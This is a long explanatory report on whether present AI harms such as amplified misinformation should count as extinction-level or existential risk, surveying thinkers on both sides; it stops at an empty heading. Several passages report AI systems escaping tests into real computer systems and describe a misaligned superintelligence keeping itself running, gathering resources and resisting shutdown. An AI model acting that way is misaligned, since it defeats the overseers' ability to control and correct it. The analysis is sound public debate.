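# Should AI harms already underway, such as amplified misinformation, count as extinction-level risk?

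## What the dispute is about and what its terms mean

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had not signed.

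Within weeks, critics answered that AI was already hurting people and that talk of extinction drew attention away from this. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected many of these replies in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and called the reasoning behind them the distraction argument. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the charge in a headline, *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru asked why anyone should trust warnings from people who were investing heavily in AI companies. An editorial in *Nature* complained that doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on problems that people already knew about, including amplified misinformation.

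On the other side, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also named misinformation in the press release as one of the "immediate AI risks". He asked governments to confront the threat to human existence too. So the two camps agree that the damage done by AI systems in use today, which this report calls present harms, is real and bad. They disagree about whether present harms belong in the same class as human extinction.

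### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Swoboda and colleagues describe the two scenarios people usually have in mind when they apply the term to AI, neither of which involves social media feeds. In the first, humans use AI to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose. A small group might, for example, use it to design a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. In the second, a very capable system may end up pursuing the wrong goal because engineers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources. If it is also superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at nearly every mental task, people may be unable to switch it off. Researchers call the work of keeping a system's goals in line with human intentions "alignment".

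Existential risk is a philosopher's term, and a much wider one. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they touch and by whether the victims can recover. His own examples fill the grid:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

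An existential risk, in the bottom right corner, is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Still, a genocide that wipes out a whole people is not an existential risk under this scheme, and someone who works with survivors of mass violence might understandably find the vocabulary cold.

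The definition is also broad, because a catastrophe can qualify without killing everyone. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided existential risks into four classes, only one of which is human extinction. In the others, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches its full technological powers in an irreparably bad form, or reaches them with good prospects and then ruins those prospects. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with human extinction.

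A government that used AI surveillance and propaganda to hold power forever would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if nobody died, but it would not add to extinction risk. The difference matters a good deal for misinformation, which is unlikely to kill everyone. It is more plausible that a public unable to agree on basic facts would be easier to trap in a dystopia or slower to rebuild after a disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the 2023 statement, later described an accumulative pathway of roughly this kind, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse permanently.

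Permanence is the hard part to establish. Bostrom expected people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of global civilization, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. Anyone who says that social media feeds are ruining public life beyond repair needs to explain this too.

Few people in the public debate keep to these definitions. Swoboda and colleagues found "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" used loosely on both sides. Bengio, who worries about extinction, treats the three words as synonyms in an article on catastrophic risk. Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without noting the shifts. Aidan Gomez, another critic, treats "existential threats" and "long-term risks" as the same thing, although a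 risk can be one without being the other. Swoboda and colleagues propose to read "existential risk" as mainly the risk of extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate discuss. This reading describes usage fairly, but it leaves out collapse and dystopia, the outcomes that present harms could most plausibly help to bring about.

### How feeds rank posts

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Much of it reaches people through a feed, the scrolling list of posts on a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X. Because no one could read every post, the platform uses a recommender algorithm, software that chooses and orders what each user sees.

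Designs vary, but they usually follow similar steps. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A statistical model trained on records of past behavior estimates how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The company gives each reaction a weight that reflects how much it wants that reaction. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

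Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected points, with a like worth 1 point, a comment 10 and a share 20. A sober report about a new vaccine has a 5% chance of getting a like from some user, a 0.5% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20. A false story that the vaccine causes infertility has only a 4% chance of a like, but a 3% chance of a comment (perhaps an angry correction) and a 2% chance of a share. It scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.74 and ranks above the report. The numbers are invented, but the formula resembles real ones. A false story can rank higher even if nobody at the company prefers falsehood, because accuracy doesn't affect the score unless engineers include it, as some have done by lowering the scores of posts that fact-checkers rated false.

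Amplification is the reach a recommender algorithm gives a post beyond what it would get in a neutral ordering, usually a newest-first list of posts from followed accounts. If a post would reach 1,000 people in that list and reaches 3,000 in the ranked feed, amplification accounts for 2,000 of them. The list isn't entirely neutral, since it favors whoever posts most often. Misinformation can also spread without amplification, as when friends forward a rumor to each other in private messages.

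Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are a different technology from recommender algorithms. A recommender algorithm finds an audience for things that others have made, whereas a chatbot writes new text in reply to one person's request. If that text is false, the error originates in the software and reaches only one reader unless somebody passes it on. A person can post a chatbot's fabrication, which a feed then shows to a million others. Still, the extinction warnings are mostly about the successors of chatbots, and hardly anyone expects the ranking software behind a video app to become superintelligent. An argument that runs from feeds to extinction has to account for this difference.

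### What "should count" can mean

Someone who asks whether amplified misinformation should count as an extinction-level risk may be asking about classification (whether the harm itself is that severe), causation (whether it could lead to extinction) or priority (whether it deserves as much attention, money and legislation as the risk of extinction does). People often take an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

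An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how the answers can differ. Branko Marcetic recounts it from CNN's reporting in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). An analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to put together a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report falsely described the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The US military prepared to intercept and board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

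The incident was not an extinction-level harm, since the boarding never happened. Marcetic thinks a similar error could lead to extinction, because a war between the United States and China could go nuclear. A cautious reader might accept that possibility but consider it remote, since a boarding would have to lead to a battle, the battle to a nuclear war, and the war would have to leave no survivors. The same reader can consistently say that such errors deserve urgent attention, because making analysts check what a chatbot tells them takes little effort and the risk of even a small war is reason enough to do it.

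Classification is the easiest of the three to settle for misinformation, which has not caused human extinction. People who call present harms catastrophic rarely mean that they have. For causation, asking whether a harm could lead to extinction is too weak a test, because almost anything could with enough intermediate steps. It is more useful to ask how much the harm raises the chance of extinction.

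Deciding which risks take priority involves ethics. The best-known argument for putting existential risk first is in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, some 10^16 lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The argument assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today. Bostrom assumed both to keep the case simple, and he called putting existential safety first a rule of thumb with no absolute validity. A person who thinks that governments owe more to people being hurt now will not find this calculation decisive.

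Some authors treat the questions separately. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but would put accountability first. The subtitle of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves the question of extinction open and describes other harms from AI as catastrophic either way.

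Most positions in the dispute are close to one of three views. The first is that present harms are the real AI catastrophe, and extinction is speculation that gets in the way of dealing with them. The second is that present harms are warning signs, because people who cannot control the AI they already have will probably fail to control a stronger one. The third is that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe without any superintelligent system.

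### The exchanges of September 2026

The dispute intensified again in the autumn of 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

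On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes two researchers still at the company who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Hubinger's number is an extinction risk in the strict sense, while Marks's "similarly bad outcomes" also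 includes something closer to existential risk. The Axios reporters thought it reckless to ignore such people but admitted that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

Within a week Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were all calling for a slowdown. In a Blue Rose Research survey with about 2,300 responses, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026) cites this figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a think tank has criticized its AI polls for leading questions. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety had cited a poll with a similar result, 61%. The two polls were worded differently, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that one week in September transformed public opinion.

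The replies came quickly, and most were familiar from the 2023 debate. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted Coxon's testimony about what insiders believe but saw little reason to think that they understood the world beyond their technical field. He had never seen a careful explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing every one of them. He thought years of such talk had mostly made the AI companies richer. Richard Seymour made a similar charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives' sincerity hardly mattered, because existential risk gave them "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms that everyone already knew about. She also found the timing suspicious,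 since opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

The skeptics held different positions. Franzen mainly feared people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thought that arguing over Hubinger's percentage already conceded too much, since the AI industry had set the terms of the debate. Marcetic, writing two weeks after the resignation, agreed that rogue AI agents and a future superintelligence were worth worrying about. But he complained that the argument over them had crowded out a danger already present, which he blamed on "flawed, error-ridden technology" that people were forcing into every part of life, including war.

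## The view that present harms are the real catastrophe

Geoffrey Hinton went on CNN to "blow the whistle" on May 2, 2023, the day after news broke that he had left Google. Korn reported for the network that he wanted people to worry about how to stop machines smarter than humans from taking control. The interviewer, Jake Tapper, also asked about Hinton's silence when Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in 2020. The dismissal followed a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, though Google maintains that she resigned. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Hinton replied that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines overtaking humans.

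Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called Hinton's remark "stunning". She had earlier organized Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for drone vision software, and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that AI was already harming Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that it made no sense to deny that these harms were existential. She took Hinton to mean "Those aren't existential to me", and saw him as a rich man with nothing to fear from AI unless it took power from men like him.

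Whittaker answered Hinton as if he had dismissed bias and discrimination, when he had made a comparison. Asked by Rolling Stone India whether he stood by it, he called superior machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Still, Whittaker had noticed something odd in his choice of words. Hinton was using "existentially" to measure how serious a harm is, and on that scale a harm hardly counts until it threatens everyone.

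People who think present harms are the real catastrophe tend to treat four separate arguments as one. A reader can accept any of them and reject the others.

### Certain harms and speculative ones

The simplest argument for this view is that researchers have documented AI systems hurting people, whereas extinction by AI is a forecast. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can study only so many problems, so on this argument they should deal with the known harms first. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) sums it up: "Other AI risks are as important, and are much more urgent."

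The most detailed version comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that one species has driven another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming too much of the other, or changing the environment, and that AI is doing none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a machine that killed them would lose its own support. To do without humans, it would need a fully automated economy, from the mines to the chip factories. Building one would take a long time and give people many chances to step in, which the essay calls "checkpoints". An AI could kill enormous numbers of people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but this would be dangerous even with a fairly stupid AI.

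A superintelligent system could perhaps talk people into building what it needs. Richards and colleagues answer that the best protection is to work on the manipulation that already exists. Teaching people to recognize AI-written scams and false stories, and building software to catch them, helps now and might help later, while guesses about a superintelligence's tactics give regulators nothing to act on.

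They also compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning extinction comes before every other problem, however unlikely it is. They point out that nobody lives by this reasoning. An asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact.

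The comparison with Pascal's wager is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's calculation uses a huge but finite number of future lives, so a small enough probability would still defeat it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of everyone dying at roughly one in ten, which is far too high for the comparison to fit. Richards and colleagues concede that extinction by AI is possible and want some research on it to continue, but they deny that reducing the risk should be a global priority. That conclusion depends on the probability being very low.

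Some of their reasons for thinking so have held up better than others. A fully automated economy still doesn't exist, but it is useful as a checkpoint only if people stop there, and the evidence on whether they will is discouraging. Marcus thinks the extinction scenarios are absurd, but he finds it terrifying that people at AI companies believe their own warnings and have found justifications for carrying on.

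The claim that present harms are certain is also weaker for misinformation than for wrongful arrests. A wrongful arrest leaves a police record and a person who can describe it. False stories certainly circulate, but it is much less certain how many beliefs or votes they change. Misinformation belongs on a list of present harms, though the size of its harm is partly a forecast too.

### Existential for whom

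Whittaker makes a different argument in her reply to Hinton, one that doesn't depend on any probability. Anything that threatens to end a person's existence is an existential threat to that person. AI systems already threaten some people in this way, so existential threats from AI already exist, and nobody needs to wait for superintelligence to take them seriously.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in face recognition, calls people harmed by AI systems "the excoded", a term she uses throughout her book *Unmasking AI*. In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Strickland asked her whether superintelligent AI posed an existential risk to humanity. Buolamwini answered that she was concerned about "the x-risk of being excoded" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She mentioned weapons that can kill without a human decision, and said that AI can also kill people slowly by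 keeping them from adequate health care, housing and economic opportunity.

Her worry began when she and Gebru tested software that classifies faces and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. Police forces use related software to identify suspects. Rolling Stone India reports that in 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match and held her for 11 hours. The charges were later dropped.

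Woodruff suffered a serious wrong, but calling it a threat to her existence is a stretch. A patient whom an algorithm passes over for treatment may actually die. "Excoded" covers both cases and everything between them, so although the word is good for organizing people with a shared grievance, it is a poor test of what counts as existential. Whittaker's argument works only for harms that kill people or leave them with nothing.

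Some misinformation does kill. Suppose a parent believes the false story from the previous section, that a vaccine causes infertility, and refuses it for their child, who then dies of the disease. The harm is existential for the child. But the parent had probably read and heard many other things and might have refused anyway, so the cause of this death is less certain than the cause of Woodruff's arrest.

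### The companies behind the machines

A third argument is about blame. Automated systems cause harm because people and companies build and use them. Talk of machines with minds of their own makes the machines sound responsible, which suits the companies. Regulators should therefore ignore the imaginary machines and hold the companies responsible.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of this view in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic Parrots" is the nickname of the paper that Gebru and Google disputed. The statement came out in March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, warned of "powerful digital minds" in an open letter and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and colleagues replied, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts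 but with their builders."

They named three harms the letter had left out. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were endangering the "information ecosystem", and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They proposed making companies disclose what data they train on and how they design their models, labeling synthetic media, and holding builders accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, including gig workers and those who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the systems' worst output.

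In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender describe chatbot text as a pollutant. It sounds authoritative without citing real sources, and as it accumulates, people find it harder to locate trustworthy sources and harder to trust them once found. They also say that AI already helps hate speech and misinformation spread in languages other than English. They compare chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give stock answers to any question. That comparison is now outdated, because in 2026 several companies' models broke out of tests and into real computer systems. Their case against the companies doesn't depend on it, though, since the makers of a more capable system bear more responsibility.

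The argument about blame applies particularly well to social media feeds, because people set the rules by which an algorithm promotes a false story to millions. In the example from the previous section, someone at the company decided that a comment was worth ten times as much as a like, and someone could change that tomorrow. Companies also decide who gets to test their algorithms. Twitter had an ethics team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, that tested whether the platform's algorithms favored some politicians over others. The company got rid of the team when Elon Musk took over in 2022.

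The claim that extinction talk shields the companies is weaker. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute that Gebru founded, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Chowdhury thinks the warnings imply that only the people who built the dangerous technology are skilled enough to deal with it. That may be true, but critics can also use the same warnings against the companies. Jacob Coxon accused two companies by name, and Current Affairs treats a company's belief that its product could wipe out humanity as a reason the product should not exist. The industry's interests are also mixed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, helped write the attack on extinction talk in the Pascal comparison above.

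If an AI system did kill everyone, its builders would be responsible for that too. Gebru and colleagues give a good reason to regulate companies, but it is equally good whether or not extinction is likely.

### Who is harmed first

The last argument is that the people who tell governments which AI risks to worry about mostly escape AI's harms. Those harms fall first on people with little power, as AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* stresses. So official lists of catastrophic risks leave out harms that would look catastrophic to anyone living through them.

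Margaret Mitchell, who also worked on AI ethics at Google, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip past the discrimination and hateful language that AI was already spreading. Chowdhury said that people who fear extinction tend to be rich, white or male enough to avoid structural inequality. The philosopher Émile Torres argued that famous people sign letters like the extinction statement because extinction would reach the elite too, and that they don't sign such letters about risks that affect only marginalized people (HOLO, *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter*, 2023).

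In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro tried to test this idea on the research literature. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 into fields, based on their titles and abstracts. "Safety" meant work on highly capable systems, such as aligning them or preventing catastrophic misuse, while "ethics" meant work on harms to people and groups. Safety grew from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

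Some of this follows from the definitions. A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, even though catastrophes harm many people. The scheme also classifies most work on social bias as ethics, along with 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse. Silva acknowledges the problem with bias and adds a check that doesn't depend on the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Stronger evidence comes from studies which found that filters for toxic language, built to make systems safer, harm speakers of African American English. These studies also presented their results as ethics.

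Silva concludes that severity doesn't decide what counts as catastrophe and what counts as bias, and that it depends on whose harm is at stake. The study didn't measure severity, so it can't show this. One of its own findings also sits badly with the theory. Just 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with the classic nightmares, such as deceptive models and biological weapons. If fear for their own skins were steering these researchers, one would expect rather more. (Silva also quotes Hinton's comparison with bias and discrimination but cuts the half in which he calls for confronting them urgently.)

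The argument explains why people listened to some warnings and not others. It can't establish which warnings are true, because a risk that mainly frightens rich people may still be real. Torres accepts that marginalized people would die along with everyone else if AI killed humanity, but objects that if all the money goes to preventing extinction, they lose whether or not it happens.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

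In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake imitating a news report from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, spread on social media. It showed the favorite, Catherine Connolly, pulling out of the race. Meta and YouTube took copies down, but only after many thousands of voters had seen it. That same week, Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, argued that the deepfake was the real threat and that superintelligence was a fabricated one that lets the real harms continue. Marx also cited the largest study then available, in which AI tools misrepresented the news 45% of the time.

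The video is a good example of a harm that social media can spread within hours, but it is fairly weak evidence of catastrophe. Marx admitted that nobody could yet tell what effect it would have, and Connolly went on to win by a wide margin.

Branko Marcetic, writing in Jacobin in September 2026, chose deadlier examples. Besides the false report about the Chinese ship, he describes an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had cut the work of choosing targets from hours to a few minutes by feeding their intelligence into Maven, a tool supplied by Palantir that grew out of the project Whittaker organized against at Google. They assumed Maven would flag any errors, and it didn't. Marcetic argues that AI is dangerous here because people trust it more than it deserves, so the danger doesn't depend on AI outsmarting them. He also discusses students who let chatbots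 write their essays and do some of their thinking, which may well be bad for them but is not comparable to the bombing of a school.

Marcus agrees that AI is already doing harm and sees many real risks ahead. He disputes the last step of the extinction scenario, from a hostile superintelligence to the death of every human. He grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he thinks the scenario's proponents know nothing about how wars work. The best account of that step he has found is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he thought even that was weak.

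These writers agree only in part. Marx considers superintelligence unrealistic and the industry's warnings "a calculated move", whereas Marcus thinks at least some of the companies mean what they say. Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people worse judges of the technology. Marcetic, unlike Marx, thinks superintelligence is worth worrying about. Marcus signed the pause letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked, but not the extinction statement two months later (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023).

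They also disagree about how bad present harms could get, and this matters more for misinformation. Marcetic thinks an AI error could start a war that threatens the species. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reports a similar scenario that Marcus described in 2023, in which someone uses AI to cause mayhem in the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates to nuclear war. Marcus said "I don't know" about whether that would mean extinction. Anyone who takes these scenarios seriously already partly accepts the view that present harms can lead to an existential catastrophe.

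### Does "existential" change its meaning?

The main objection to the view concerns Whittaker's and Buolamwini's use of the word "existential". Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Existential threats should come before other problems.
2. AI already poses existential threats to some people.
3. So these threats should come before other problems.

The first line is plausible if "existential" means a threat to humanity as a whole, but the second is true only if it means a threat to somebody's existence. No single meaning makes both lines convincing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates severity from scope, much as Bostrom's grid does. A fatal denial of medical care is as severe as possible for the patient, but it affects one person. If a threat to one person's existence counts as existential, then so do heart disease and drunk driving, and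 the word no longer identifies anything special about AI.

Whittaker replies in a Slate interview, which Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. If a threat counts as existential only once it reaches the most privileged person in the world, she says, then the harms other people suffer "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person". On this account, philosophers chose the narrow meaning of "existential", and in doing so chose whose losses would be described in the strongest terms. Applying the word to present harms therefore doesn't give it a new meaning.

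She is right that the definition was a choice. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh notes that Bostrom's definition covers more than humans, but she limits her own to humanity and calls this "pragmatic". But it doesn't follow that the definition ignores the powerless. Humanity includes them. A disaster that killed only the poor wouldn't qualify because other people would survive, and the same is true of one that killed only billionaires.

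The reply is much stronger for communities than for individuals. The destruction of a people is as permanent as extinction, because its language and way of life don't come back and it has no descendants to rebuild them. Bostrom classifies genocide as "local", which accurately describes its scope. But to give it a lower priority, he also needs his assumptions about adding up present and future lives. Someone who rejects those assumptions can accept all of his definitions and still give genocide the higher priority.

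The objection defeats the claim that a harm belongs in the same class as extinction because it is existential for its victims, but it doesn't show that the harm can wait. Whittaker's reply shows that a label invented to describe scope can't settle priority by itself. One option is to rely less on the label. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between existential risks and other risks, at least as a way of dividing up the field that studies them. Critics of the extinction warnings could also drop the word "existential", since their arguments about certainty, blame and power don't depend on it. If a harm is killing people and we know who is responsible and how to stop it, we have a good reason to act.

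The word "existential" fits some cases of misinformation better than others. The Connolly deepfake threatened an election but not anyone's existence. False stories about vaccines can kill, but the deaths happen family by family. The hardest test of the narrow definition is a social media feed that helps turn a majority against a minority until the killing starts. Critics accuse Facebook of having done this in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

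## The view that present harms warn of something larger

On the second view of present harms, amplified misinformation is evidence that a larger failure of the same kind is likely. Someone can hold this view and still be sure that misinformation itself will never kill everyone. The view's best-known advocate is probably Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigned against the harms of social media before it turned to AI. Harris did not hold this view at first, and how he came to it helps to separate two claims that people often confuse.

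### From *The Social Dilemma* to "first contact"

Harris was the central figure in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media that Netflix released in September 2020. VentureBeat reported before the release that many of the experts in it considered these technologies an existential threat to humanity. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier came closest to saying so, predicting that another twenty years of the status quo will "probably destroy our civilization through willful ignorance" (transcript, Scraps from the Loft, 2020). He expects people to fail to deal with climate change, degrade their democracies and ruin the economy, and says we probably "don't survive".

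Harris was more careful, saying in the film, "It's not about the technology being the existential threat." He sees the threat as "the worst in society", which the technology brings out. He argues that if people can't agree on what is true, they can't solve any of their other problems. On this view, misinformation is a risk factor, which means it would not end humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

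Six days after the film's release, Grimes (2020) posted *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them work on existential risk. Pablo Stafforini, who had not seen the film, thought many of the effects were terrible but could not see how they amounted to existential catastrophe, except perhaps through surveillance that led to a permanent dystopia. Grimes replied that disinformation spreads six times faster than the truth, and that this makes it harder for a democracy to reach agreement. Stefan Schubert linked to several studies suggesting that fake news and echo chambers were smaller problems than people thought, though he said he didn't know the literature well. When another member asked whether citizens actually knew less than before social media, Grimes offered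 survey data on trust in institutions, which doesn't measure what citizens know.

Other replies turned to AI itself. Lê Nguyên Hoang pointed out that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommender algorithms than into GPT-3, then the leading language model. He argued that anyone who feared a powerful maximizing machine should therefore fear the ones that already existed. This part of his case is weaker now, because the systems that frighten people today descend from GPT-3. A commenter called Ofer worried that failures in a feed might be very hard to detect, because a single company acts on billions of people and may not be looking for them. If so, feeds could become dangerous with little warning.

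Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tested Harris's case that December in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020). He liked the film's conclusions but found its arguments incomplete. He pointed out that people had also panicked about bicycles and Pac-Man, that tabloids had sold sensational stories for centuries, and that plenty of Americans in the 1970s knew nobody who had voted for Nixon. He thought critics were comparing social media with an ideal world of calm reflection when they should compare it with what came before. He also wondered whether the internet would have spread conspiracy theories just as well without recommender algorithms.

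Harris had a good answer to the last point. In 2000, a crank with a website had to find his own audience, but Facebook later supplied one by recommending groups to its users. A new mother who joined a group about homemade baby food would get recommendations for anti-vaccine groups, and after joining one of those, for groups about flat-earth theories and chemtrails. According to Harris, leaked Facebook research found that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups. The figure doesn't show how many of these people would have found such groups anyway, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm made no difference.

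Harris was less convincing about his overall theory. He described a "climate change of culture" in which shorter attention spans, loneliness, polarization and distrust all come from one business model. When the conversation turned to particular effects, he asked Wiblin to zoom out, because companies change their algorithms from month to month. That is true, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. Climate scientists persuaded people of their unified explanation by making predictions that others could check against measured temperatures.

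Harris told The Great Simplification (2026) that in January 2023 people inside AI companies called him and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, to warn that a big jump in capabilities was coming and that competition between the companies was out of control. Harris had not been following AI closely. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and gave a talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", to officials, journalists and technologists. In March they published an essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, The New York Times' *Yuval Harari on Threats to Humanity Posed by A.I* (2023). One line in it made the comparison with social media famous: "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost."

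In the talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Raskin called the first contact "curation AI", because it only chose what people saw, and the second "creation AI", because it makes new things. Harris said the engineers behind the first were only trying to maximize engagement, and nobody intended the addiction, fake news and polarization that followed. He and Raskin said they were not there to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which a machine smarter than people improves itself and kills everyone, though Raskin called it a real concern. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) By 2026 Harris was discussing loss of control openly. He described the feed as a "little baby AI" that was misaligned with children's mental health and with democracy, and warned about AI systems that outdo people at hacking and military strategy.

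In 2020, then, the argument was that feeds would help cause a catastrophe, and by 2023 it was mainly that they were evidence one was coming. The second argument depends much less on what the feeds do. If every social network shut down tomorrow, misinformation on them could no longer weaken society, but the lesson about what happens when companies rush to release powerful software would remain. That lesson is partly technical, about what machines do when people give them a goal, and partly institutional, about whether governments can restrain the companies that build them.

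### How an algorithm could change its users

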